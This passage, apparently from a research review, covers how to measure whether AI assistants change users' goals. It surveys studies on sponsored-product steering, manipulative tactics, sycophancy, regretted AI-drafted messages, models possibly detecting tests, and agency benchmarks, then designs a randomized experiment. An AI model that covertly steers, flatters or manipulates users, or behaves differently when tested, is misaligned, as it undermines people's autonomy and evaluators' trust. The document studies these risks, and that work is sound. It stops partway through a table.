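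This resembles the historical test of ownership. Most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by their choices. But about two-thirds of participants had preferred a dollar from the start, so many of these choices were weakly held. The alternative was also a dollar rather than another book, so someone might keep a novel that she would gladly have swapped for the one she'd have found without the chatbot. A stricter test would let people choose again from the whole catalogue.

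The published drop also covers everyone in each group, including the many who had picked an unsponsored book and had less reason to reconsider. The drop may have been larger among people who had chosen a sponsored book.

If researchers showed the nurse the transcript and asked whether she still wants the degree, she might say yes because a degree is better than nothing. They would learn more by also describing a teaching certificate and a job in a day clinic, and asking which of the three she would now choose.

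### Following advice in everyday life

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether people act on AI advice about their own lives. The researchers recruited 2,302 UK adults, most of whom talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A comparison group talked to it about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

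Of the people who had discussed a problem with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. When the chatbot had access to personal details, such as their answers to earlier questionnaires, 77.7% said so, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. Even when an AI model judged the advice to be high-stakes, more than 60% of people said they had followed it.

These figures show that people are willing to act on what a chatbot suggests, but not how much the chatbot changed what they did. Nobody checked the reports, and some people would have done the same things anyway. In the comparison group, 59.5% said they had followed the advice. We can't subtract one figure from the other to find the effect of the conversation, because following advice about a hobby may be easier or less urgent than following advice about a marriage. To measure that effect, the researchers would have needed to ask people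 who didn't get the advice whether they had taken the same steps.

Participants also chose their own problems, so much of the advice probably served goals they already had. If the nurse asked about night shifts and the chatbot told her to speak to her manager, she could follow the advice without changing her goal. If it told her to look into management degrees and she did, she might have acquired a new goal, but she would count as having followed the advice either way.

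Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice that surprised them. Surprising advice could introduce a new goal or offer an unexpected way to reach an old one. The researchers did not vary how surprising the advice was, so they can't tell whether surprise made people follow it.

The researchers detected no lasting benefit from the advice. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem reported slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the two groups no longer differed detectably. People who had followed the advice reported larger gains than people who hadn't, but this was also true in the hobby group, so those who follow advice may simply be more motivated to improve their lives.

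Under Sheldon and Elliot's model of self-concordance, the lack of a gain could equally mean that the chatbot led people to goals that didn't suit them or that people were still working on goals that did. Two or three weeks is a short time to achieve anything important, and the study didn't measure whether people had reached their goals.

A single conversation may also be a poor guide to regular use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Changes in how close they felt to the chatbot, and in how useful and competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. As evidence that people do not accept advice blindly, the paper cites an earlier experiment in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it came with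 poor reasons.

### When does a changed answer mean a changed goal?

The outcomes in these studies can each change while a person's goals stay the same.

| What changes | What might happen to the nurse | Why her goal could be the same |
|---|---|---|
| A value rating | She gives achievement more weight for half an hour | She still only wants fewer night shifts |
| A moral verdict | She stops thinking that leaving bedside care is selfish | She has no wish to leave |
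| A purchase | She pays for a more expensive course guide | She had already decided to study |
| Acting on a suggestion | She asks her manager for day shifts | Day shifts were what she wanted in the first place |

The reverse is also possible. The nurse might give up her old hope of working in intensive care after the assistant mentions the night shifts, though she buys nothing and follows no advice. Her answers on the values questionnaire might also stay the same, since she could value achievement and caring for others as much as before but no longer hope to pursue them in intensive care.

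The best-supported finding in these experiments is that an assistant instructed to promote an option can change which option people choose. This affects people's goals when the options are themselves goals. An assistant that can nearly triple the rate at which people pick a sponsored novel might also influence which of several careers someone explores, especially if she has no firm preference. But she will have many more chances to reconsider a career than a free e-book, and friends, family and experience of the work may change her mind. The experiments can't be used to estimate how often an assistant's influence would last under those conditions.

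Results from one topic may not apply to another either. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments using Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They recorded participants' beliefs about a topic in public policy, finance or health before and after a conversation. They then tested separately whether participants would commit to an action in principle and whether they would put money behind it. The AI's influence differed between topics and countries.

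How often the AI used manipulative tactics also did not reliably predict how much it influenced people. A researcher who found flattery and false urgency throughout the nurse's transcript would have good reason to criticise the assistant. But to find out whether the nurse's goals had changed, the researcher would still have to ask her what she wanted before the conversation and what she wants now.

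## What can chat records and tests of the AI model show?

Chat records show how people use an assistant when no researcher has given them a task, while tests of the model show how it responds to requests that researchers have written. Researchers can use either to find situations in which an assistant could change someone's goals, but they can't tell whether it did, because neither includes a record of what the person wanted beforehand.

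### Three ways a conversation could disempower someone

*Who's in Charge?*, the main study of chat records, covers about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Mrinank Sharma, who worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published it with colleagues in January 2026.

The researchers call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentic to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. The term concerns how people understand and respond to their situation, so a prisoner could be empowered in this sense and a millionaire disempowered. Anthropic illustrates the three forms with someone who is deciding whether to quit a job:

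- Reality distortion: Claude gives them a false idea of how well they would suit other work.
- Value judgement distortion: they start to put job titles or pay above creative fulfilment, which matters more to them.
- Action distortion: they send a cover letter that Claude wrote, which stresses qualifications they aren't confident in and leaves out what really motivates them.

Changing one's behaviour, losing a skill or deferring to someone else counts as disempowerment only if it leads to one of these problems. For example, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS is no less empowered.

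Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean lasting principles of the kind Schwartz studied, so their idea of authenticity is close to the fit standard of goal ownership. A transcript rarely shows someone's lasting principles, and it ends when the conversation does. The nurse's transcript would show that she made a shortlist of degrees, but not that she had wanted for ten years to run a ward, or that she let the deadline pass in March.

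Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of the three distortions. They compare this to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness, so the potential exists even if she always acts in the patient's interests.

### How Claude rated the conversations

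The analysis had four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. About 110,000 remained.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these for all three forms of potential, as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four factors that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability.
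3. If the potential was moderate or severe, Opus looked for signs that the person had actually been disempowered, such as regret.
4. Software grouped summaries of similar conversations, so that researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's chats.

To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level unless the person had chosen "severe". With only one human rater, we also can't tell whether two people would agree about which judgements were authentic.

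### Rating the nurse's conversation

The published rating rules depend heavily on who makes the decisions and whose values the assistant appeals to. If the assistant recommends a job because the user said she values stability, the only possible concern is action distortion. If it recommends the job for its higher pay, though she has never said pay is a priority, it has also introduced a value of its own.

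Here is how the rules would probably apply to different versions of the nurse's conversation, assuming that everything the assistant told her was true:

| What happens | Value judgement distortion potential | Action distortion potential |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant asks what she finds hardest and where she wants to be in five years, and she settles on a degree | None | None |
| She keeps asking what to do, and it keeps telling her, citing her wish for day shifts | None | Moderate |
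| She keeps asking what to do, and it recommends management because of the pay, which she has never mentioned | At least mild | Moderate |
| She also lets it decide about her relationships, her money and what to eat | Depends on its reasons | Severe |

The first version, the conversation she actually had, gets the lowest possible rating because, under the rules, questions that help users clarify their goals count as a sign that the user is in charge. But those questions could have led her to a goal she would reject on reflection. The ratings are better at detecting an assistant that takes over someone's decisions than one that steers those decisions by asking questions.

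### How common was it?

Anthropic published approximate rates for each level:

| Form of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe rates are especially uncertain. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating for action distortion to one ordinary conversation in 10,000, those mistakes would account for more than half of the reported rate, and a check on 50 conversations couldn't rule them out. The first step also caused some underestimation. In a separate test, Haiku removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for at least one form. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

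The differences between topics are more trustworthy because they are large. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 5% of those about health and under 1% of those about software. The rate for education and career was also under 1%, but this is weak evidence that the rate is low for career advice. That category included more than a third of all conversations, and many of them were presumably about homework or job applications rather than what to do with one's life.

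A later Anthropic study examined requests for personal guidance in a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that about 6% of the conversations sought such guidance, and 26% of those concerned careers. Willison (2026) quotes the study as finding that Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or praise, in 9% of guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships. In relationship guidance, the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 was half that of the previous version.

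Reducing sycophancy addresses only part of the problem. A sycophantic assistant is most likely to strengthen a goal the user already has. The nurse's assistant introduced a new goal, which it could do without flattering her.

### Regret as evidence of actual change

These records come closest to showing a change that people don't endorse when users return to a conversation and say they regret what they did. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. In one group of roughly 50 cases, people had sent partners, relatives or love interests messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, and typical comments included "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

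These comments suggest that people had acted against their own values, although some may have regretted a message only because it was badly received. The comments mostly concern single messages rather than long-term goals. The nurse might not regret her degree until two years into it, and she would then have little reason to tell the assistant.

Looking for regret in chat records, like surveying people about what they endorse, misses the people whom an assistant influenced most successfully. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and most of these users still held their new beliefs. Some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. The study found no actual value judgement distortion in this sample, but people whose values had changed might not know it, so the researchers may have missed some cases.

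### Higher approval, and a rise over time

Claude's users can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, and found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs of actual action distortion, partly because regret counted as one of those signs. People who had adopted false beliefs still gave a higher share of thumbs up than average.

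This matters because companies use people's preferences to train their models. The researchers tested one preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 invented conversations. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so in this test ordinary training did little to encourage or discourage the behaviour.

Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before, but they can't fully explain the rise because it continued over several months. A shift toward personal topics can't fully explain it either, because rates also rose within those topics. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Fewer people may also have left ratings to complain about basic mistakes as Claude made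 fewer of them, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of those rated. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### What records offer that experiments don't

Chat records can reveal events too rare for an experiment to catch. If severe action distortion potential occurs in one conversation in 6,000, an experiment with 500 people who each have one conversation will most likely include no cases. A sample of 1.5 million conversations should include about 250.

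People in the records also chose their own problems and how long to talk about them. Some asked Claude to script their romantic messages over more than 100 exchanges. It would be hard to reproduce this in a 20-minute session with paid volunteers, and unethical to encourage it. But people weren't randomly assigned to talk to Claude, so the records can't show what they would have done without it.

Researchers outside AI companies have less chat data. The best-known public collection, WildChat, contains conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used past conversations to predict how new models would behave. WildChat data roughly predicted which failures would be more common, but recent private data from OpenAI gave more accurate predictions.

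WildChat is also a poor source for following individuals. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) linked WildChat conversations by IP address, and the 2.5 million left after cleaning came from 1.8 million addresses. That is an average of about 1.4 conversations per address, and several people may share an address.

### Testing the model without people

Tests of the model avoid some of these problems by giving every assistant the same requests. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that they think support human agency, which they define as the capacity to shape one's future through one's own actions. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 generated 3,000 possible requests, and the researchers kept a varied set of 500.

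| Behaviour | What happens in a test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | The request leaves out crucial information | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | The user puts an unusual value above something like money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | The user's message contains one false claim | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | The user wants the model to make a major life decision | 39% |
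| Encourage learning | A student wants guidance without being given the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | The user proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33% |

Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each reply by starting at 10 and deducting points for specific faults. In one test, a statistics student asked for help understanding a puzzling result, but didn't want a direct explanation. Claude 3 Haiku explained it anyway. It lost 7 points for giving the answer, 5 for leaving the student nothing to work out, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 2 for suggesting no further learning. The deductions added up to 18, so it received the minimum score of zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment the student could run and scored 10.

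Models that did well on one behaviour often did badly on another. Anthropic's models were the best at leaving important decisions to the user, averaging 60%, but the worst at avoiding value manipulation, at 25%. An overall agency score would not show this difference.

The two behaviours closest to goal shift are only partly relevant to it. The researchers built the tests of value manipulation around odd priorities, such as a fondness for palindromes, to avoid moral and political disputes. These tests measure whether a model respects a strange value that the user has stated, but not whether it would give a tired nurse with no firm plans a new ambition. Every test is also a single request and reply, so none resembles her forty-minute conversation.

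People disagreed considerably about what supports a person's agency. When 468 crowdworkers rated 900 of the replies, agreement between an individual and the average of the others was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between o3 and the human average was 0.58, so o3 reflects the average opinion better than a typical crowdworker does, but that average doesn't show how much people disagreed.

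### Longer conversations with simulated users

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to conversations of up to six exchanges. It adapted 809 measures from 26 sets of tests, including HumanAgencyBench, and applied them to ten recent models. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and tried to make each model fail, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the results.

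On agency and purpose, the models showed the desired behaviour in 56% of the relevant tests and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 44%. These figures come from deliberate stress tests, so they don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Some of the failures may also be due to faulty measures. In one set of tests about intruding on people's planning, all ten models failed every test for harmful behaviour, and the researchers want to check the scoring before attributing the failures to the models.

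A test that scores only the first or last reply can miss the point at which a model makes the decision for the user. In one conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help choosing between a stable but stagnant job and a better one far from family and friends. Terra first offered a way to compare them. When the user grew frustrated and demanded an answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." After the user challenged this, Terra replied that it had been too certain and went back to discussing the pros and cons.

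Six exchanges may still be too few. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used simulated users with mental health problems and found that chatbots' concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on.

### Measuring control over agents

The question matters more with AI agents because they act as well as advise. An agent could suggest the degree to the nurse and also submit the application. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Combodied Agents* that researchers should judge agents partly by whether people can still choose, refuse, correct mistakes and recover from them, and whether those people become more capable over time. A simple test would be to have users change their minds halfway through a task. *When History Overrides Intent* examines whether users can revise an earlier direction in this way and keep their authority over what the AI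 carries out.

*Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), which is about emotional support, proposes a formula for autonomy:

autonomy = average of (volition × direction × evaluation)

Volition means the person takes up the guidance voluntarily. Direction means goals she endorses guide the work, and evaluation means she can assess, revise or reject what the AI produces. If we score each part as 0 or 1, a suggestion counts only if it meets all three conditions, because the formula multiplies the parts. Suppose the nurse willingly follows four suggestions. If three serve goals she endorses, and she can assess only two of those three, her score is 2/4, or 0.5.

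Under the formula, as in self-determination theory, people can accept guidance without losing autonomy. But the direction score depends on which goals the person endorses. If the assistant has already persuaded the nurse to want the degree, every later step toward it will count as serving her own goal. To prevent this, researchers would have to use the goals she endorsed before the assistant began to help.

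Developers can also use such measures to train a model or choose among its replies. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) defines a score that rises with helpfulness and support for autonomy, and falls with coercion and encouraging dependency. A system that used this kind of score to choose among its possible replies scored higher than conventionally trained systems. That is unsurprising, since its replies were chosen using the score, and it doesn't show that users kept more control over their lives.

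### Delegation can be reasonable

Many people have good reasons to hand over decisions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people distinguish between how much work an AI should do, how much it should lead and who should make the important decisions. They also wanted to keep doing some activities themselves because they valued taking part. The nurse might let an agent compare forty courses and fill in the forms, as long as she decides whether to apply.

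Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the higher approval ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer. But their rules give higher ratings when people repeatedly ask what to do, since a transcript seldom shows whether they have thought about deferring. HumanAgencyBench also deducts points when a model makes a decision that the user explicitly asked it to make. Sturgeon and colleagues don't want developers to treat its scores as targets, and they recognise that some users will prefer lower-scoring models. A high rating under Sharma and colleagues' rules or a low HumanAgencyBench score is a reasonable basis for asking the person what she wanted, but it doesn't prove that she lost control.

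### A well-behaved model can still change someone's goals

Good test results are no more conclusive. Models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not determine whether the models in their study had detected the test. They also point out that passing a test of support for agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous.

A model that behaves as well in ordinary use as it does in tests could still change what people aim for. Suppose the nurse's AI assistant asks clarifying questions, corrects her mistakes about entry requirements and declines to choose a career for her. It would do well on HumanAgencyBench, but she might still apply for a degree she would otherwise never have considered, because the assistant happened to mention managers' hours. A blunter assistant that told her to apply would lose points, even if she had spent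 ten years wanting to run a ward and had asked it to push her.

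## How should an experiment test whether AI changed a person's goals?

An assistant has changed the nurse's goals if they now differ from what they would have been without it. Comparing her goals before and after the conversation can't show this, because they might have changed anyway, perhaps after a bad week of nights or because a colleague mentioned the degree. The comparison would also miss an assistant's effect on a goal that stayed the same. For example, she might have stopped hoping to work in intensive care by March if talking to an assistant hadn't kept her hoping.

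Suppose a researcher scores the nurse 1 if management is her first choice of career two weeks later and 0 if it isn't. The effect of the assistant on her is:

effect = (her score after using the assistant) − (her score if she had not used it)

Suppose a nurse scores 1 if she chooses management and 0 if she doesn't. The assistant's effect on her is her score with it minus her score without it. This is 1 if the assistant led her to choose management, −1 if it put her off and 0 if it made no difference. Nobody can observe both scores for the same person, so researchers can only assign people at random to use the assistant or not and compare the averages. An average can hide effects that cancel out. If an assistant leads ten nurses in a hundred to choose management and puts off ten others, the average effect is zero, even though the assistant has changed what twenty nurses want.

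### What "without the assistant" means

"Without the assistant" could mean that the nurse would have filed the rota form and gone to bed, written in a notebook, or rung her sister, who might also have suggested management. The assistant could have a large effect compared with one of these alternatives and none compared with another. Kanwal and Tran similarly propose measuring changes in preferences against a baseline, defined as how those preferences would have developed under some other system. They say the right baseline depends partly on people's culture and stage of development.

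The baseline may also reflect earlier AI use. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) raises this problem for systems that choose which posts or videos to show people. These systems may already have changed their users' preferences, so predicting how those preferences will develop from now on misses the earlier changes. Likewise, an experiment on people who have used chatbots for years can test the effect of another conversation, but not what they would want if they had never used a chatbot. Researchers should at least ask participants whether they have already discussed their careers with a chatbot.

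### An illustrative experiment

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers recruit nurses who are unhappy with their hours and say at the outset that they would be happy to move into either ward management or clinical teaching.

1. A week before the main session, each nurse lists her goals in her own words, ranks them and rates her reasons for each. She then marks which career she prefers on a scale from 0 (definitely teaching) to 100 (definitely management). She also says whether she would mind an assistant suggesting a career she hadn't asked about.
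2. The researchers randomly assign her to one of six groups for a 20-minute session. She gets no help, reflects in writing, talks to a human careers adviser, or talks to one of three AI assistants. One assistant has no instructions to favour either career, one favours management and one favours teaching.
3. Right after the session and again two weeks later, she lists and ranks her goals and marks the scale, without seeing her earlier answers.
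4. At two weeks she also receives an offer that costs her something to accept and takes a memory test. The researchers then tell her how the experiment worked and ask her to choose again.

The ranking matters because people can change their priorities without dropping a goal. The nurse might still want to be home for dinner with her children, but rank that goal fourth instead of first.

Even a rough answer recorded beforehand can be informative. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people said which way they were leaning before they made decisions such as how much money to send someone else. Although they earned nothing for answering accurately, people in the comparison group who leaned in different directions made detectably different choices in 29 of 30 tasks.

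### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What it tests | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral AI and no help | Whether a session with the assistant changes goals at all | Time spent thinking, new information, encouragement and the conversation itself |
| Neutral AI and written reflection | What the assistant adds to thinking about the same questions alone | Conversation, information and encouragement |
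| Neutral AI and a human adviser | Whether the assistant has a different effect from a person | What each of them says, and how people react to knowing which one they are talking to |
| AI favouring management and AI favouring teaching | Whether the goal the assistant favours affects the goal people end up with | The different ways an assistant can favour something, such as mentioning it first or describing it in more detail |

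For the second comparison, the writing exercise has to prompt about as much reflection as the conversation does. In the AI coaching trial, Schimpf and colleagues checked this by asking participants to what extent they had gone through a structured reflection. The average ratings were similar, at 4.45 out of 7 with the coach and 4.13 with the questionnaire. Participants rated the coach as much more interactive, at 5.07 compared with 1.97 for the questionnaire. The two groups therefore differed mainly in conversation, as intended, though the researchers acknowledge that there were other differences.

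A poorly chosen comparison group can hide an effect. In the manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the comparison group read information cards that also favoured one option, so the results measure how much more the AI influenced people than slanted text did. That may be much less than the AI's total influence. The comparison group could instead chat with an AI about something unrelated. This controls for the novelty of talking to an AI, but not for the effect of thinking about the topic.

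The human advisers should be good at their job, or we would learn little about AI from the comparison. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI changed people's attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than professional canvassers did. In the nurses' experiment, experienced careers advisers could work by text chat, with the same time limit and the same facts about each career as the AI.

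Researchers should also record whom the nurses talk to between the session and the follow-up, because the session may affect whom they choose. In the lab studies in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), 70.1% of people assigned to chat with an AI later chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human. A nurse in the AI group might spend the next fortnight discussing management with a chatbot. Researchers would want to know about this even though it would be a real consequence of the session. A nurse in the no-help group might also consult a chatbot, which would make the groups look more alike.

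### Testing the direction of influence

The comparison between the two assistants that favour a career is the most useful of the four. If nurses who talked to the management assistant end up keener on management than nurses who talked to the teaching assistant, something about which career the assistant favoured must have affected them. The measure is simple:

direction effect = (average score after the management assistant) − (average score after the teaching assistant)

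Suppose the researchers want to know whether an assistant can overcome an existing preference, so they invite only nurses who lean toward teaching. These nurses average 40 on the scale, while nurses in general average 50. Because of regression to the mean, their scores will tend to rise even if nothing influences them. The first answers come a week before the session and the last ones two weeks after it. If answers given three weeks apart correlate .7 and vary by similar amounts, the expected later score is:

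50 + 0.7 × (40 − 50) = 43

Suppose also that thinking about careers for 20 minutes makes nurses 4 points keener on management, whichever assistant they talk to, and that each assistant moves them 3 points toward the career it favours.

| | Management assistant | Teaching assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average before the session | 40 | 40 |
| Regression to the mean | +3 | +3 |
| Thinking about careers | +4 | +4 |
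| Influence of the favoured career | +3 | −3 |
| Average two weeks later | 50 | 44 |

The direction effect is 50 − 44 = 6 points. Before-and-after comparisons would be misleading. They would show a 10-point rise toward management with the management assistant, over three times its real influence, and a 4-point rise toward management with the teaching assistant, as if it had argued for management.

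Regression to the mean and reflection cancel out of the direction effect because they add the same amount to both groups' averages. Random assignment gives both groups the same share of nurses with unusually low first answers, apart from chance differences, and both groups think about their careers for the same length of time. Teng and colleagues randomized which way their chatbot argued only when someone's first rating was exactly 5, the middle of the scale, so their design doesn't cancel these effects for people who gave other ratings.

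The 6 points are the gap between two groups influenced in opposite directions, so each assistant moved people by 3 points only if both were equally effective. Researchers can check this with the neutral assistant. If the other two were equally effective and the neutral one has no leaning, nurses who use it should average 47, halfway between the other groups. But an assistant without instructions may still lean toward management, so researchers should also count how often it brings up each career.

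*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) used this design in politics. The study randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election, and adjusted for what they had said before the conversation. In the American experiment, people who talked to the pro-Harris AI were about 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who talked to the pro-Trump AI. In Canada, the equivalent gap for Mark Carney was about 8 points.

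Both favoured careers should be ones the nurse has already called acceptable. This makes the experiment less likely to harm her and means that neither assistant is simply giving better advice. The assistants should also tell the truth. In one condition, Akbulut and colleagues gave the AI a hidden aim but told it not to deceive people or invent information, and similar instructions would work here.

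The direction effect doesn't capture an influence that both assistants share. If both make nurses more ambitious and less concerned about getting home for dinner, the effect could be zero even though the nurses' priorities change a great deal. Only the comparisons with the other groups would show that change.

### Which outcomes to measure

Raters who don't know which group a nurse was in should compare her earlier and later lists of goals and decide which goals are new, dropped or only reworded. An AI rater, too, should see only the text of the goals, as in Schimpf and colleagues' trial. In that trial, missing goals were unevenly spread across the groups. Of the 31 participants with no written goals on record, 24 were in the group with no support and none had used the AI coach. Blinding can also fail if goals contain phrases typical of an AI. To check for this, raters could guess each nurse's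 group at the end to see whether they do better than chance.

The four ratings of a nurse's reasons show whether she believes in a goal or feels pressured to pursue it, and an ownership scale shows whether it feels like hers. Authorship needs separate questions. When Chi and colleagues asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how much they had authored their goals, the averages were 95 for self-written goals and 36 for AI-written ones. In the nurses' experiment, each nurse writes her own final list, so she may truthfully claim authorship of a goal that an assistant suggested. The memory test, which mixes goals the assistant raised with goals it didn't, helps show whether she knows where the idea came from.

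Researchers also need to observe what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade people in the UK to sign real petitions. They counted a signature only if someone went to a separate website and gave a name and email address. In their second experiment, the persuasive conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. But across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, how much a version changed people's attitudes was almost unrelated to how much it increased signing (the correlation was .05).

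With only 15 versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.5 to .5, so this doesn't establish that attitudes and actions are unrelated. But in the second experiment, supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. So an experiment that only asked nurses how they felt about management could be a poor guide to which assistant would get them to apply.

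Researchers have to check people's actions against the goals they listed earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the petition, while attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't. If the same happens with careers, many of the nurses who act after talking to an assistant will be pursuing something they already wanted.

The costly offer could be a choice between £20 in cash and a place on an evening taster course. Each nurse could pick a course related to management, teaching or another goal from her original list, so that she could also give up the cash for something she wanted before. The places should be real, so that researchers can see who turns up and don't have to deceive anyone.

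### Endorsement after disclosure

None of these measures shows whether a nurse would reject the change if she knew how it came about. To find out, the researchers have to show her the transcript and the assistant's instructions, and explain that the career it favoured was picked at random. They then have to give her time to think and let her choose again from all the careers she might want.

Some people will reconsider after any such revelation because they are annoyed or have had longer to think. Everyone who used an assistant should therefore go through the same procedure, including those whose assistant had no instructions to favour a career. The researchers can then recalculate the direction effect. If it falls from 6 points to 2, the nurses have undone two-thirds of the assistants' influence.

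The remaining 2 points are harder to interpret. The nurses might approve of the change, or the disclosure might have failed to undo it. The second is a serious possibility because, in the biased autocomplete experiments, explaining the AI's bias to participants did not reduce its influence, whether the explanation came before or after they wrote (Neuroscience News, *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*). The experiment should therefore also ask nurses who keep their new goal what they think of how they came to have it. Their answers won't be conclusive, since people can give good reasons for choices they never made.

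### Support, persuasion and unendorsed change

Researchers shouldn't count every change as harm. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues against trying to prevent recommender systems from causing any change in people's preferences, because people often consent to the change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) also separates permissible changes from manipulation, and emphasises people's preferences about how their own preferences should change. The nurses therefore say beforehand whether they would mind an unrequested suggestion.

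| Measure | Support for an existing goal | Welcome persuasion | Unendorsed goal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals listed beforehand | The list includes the later goal, or a broader one that it serves | The later goal is new, or has moved up the ranking | The later goal is new, or has moved up the ranking |
| Direction effect | Close to zero | Clear | Clear |
| Reasons for the goal | Mostly conviction and interest | Mostly conviction and interest | Sometimes guilt or pressure, but possibly conviction |
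| Felt ownership | Usually high | Often high | Low or high |
| Memory of the source | Usually accurate | Accurate or mistaken | Accurate or mistaken |
| Costly action | She acts on a goal she already had | She acts on the new goal | She may act on the new goal |
| Choice after disclosure | She keeps the goal | She keeps the goal with the alternatives in front of her | She returns to an earlier goal or picks another |

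The first two rows help distinguish support from a change of goal. Only the last row reliably distinguishes welcome persuasion from a goal shift the person doesn't endorse, so researchers can't tell those two apart without a disclosure stage, even if they add more questionnaires.

Most of the rows can describe one nurse, but the direction effect describes only groups. If 40% of nurses choose management after using one assistant and 30% after using the other, the net difference is ten nurses in a hundred. The experiment can't show which of the 40 chose management because of the assistant. A nurse who had always wanted to run a ward but forgot to list that goal would look the same as one whom the assistant had persuaded.

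### Participants who guess the purpose, and questions that create goals

Participants sometimes give the answers they think researchers want. Comparing two assistants doesn't solve this problem. A nurse whose assistant keeps praising management may think the researchers want her to favor management, while a nurse with the other assistant may conclude the opposite. Their answers would then differ even if neither had changed her mind. Participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results might not carry over to real political settings (Nature Asia, 2025).

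The taster course helps, because few people would give up £20 and an evening to please a researcher they have never met. Researchers could also ask the nurses at the end, before the disclosure, what they thought the experiment was about, and check whether the direction effect appears among those who hadn't guessed.

Listing goals beforehand may also change them. A nurse who writes "be home for dinner" at the top of her list may defend that goal more firmly a week later, or writing the list may give her a new ambition. This would affect both groups equally, so it wouldn't create a false direction effect. But it could make the nurses easier or harder to influence than people who open a chatbot without preparation. To find out, researchers could have a random half of each group skip the first list and compare the direction effect between the halves. The nurses who skipped it would still count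 in the main comparison, although researchers couldn't tell which of their goals had changed.

### Uneven dropout

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they can stop being comparable if more people leave one group than another. The Behavioural Insights Team had this problem in an August 2025 experiment, reported in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). The experiment tested whether a chatbot reduced common errors of judgement, such as sticking with a worse option because you have already paid for it.

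| Group | Finished the experiment | Typical time taken |
|---|---|---|
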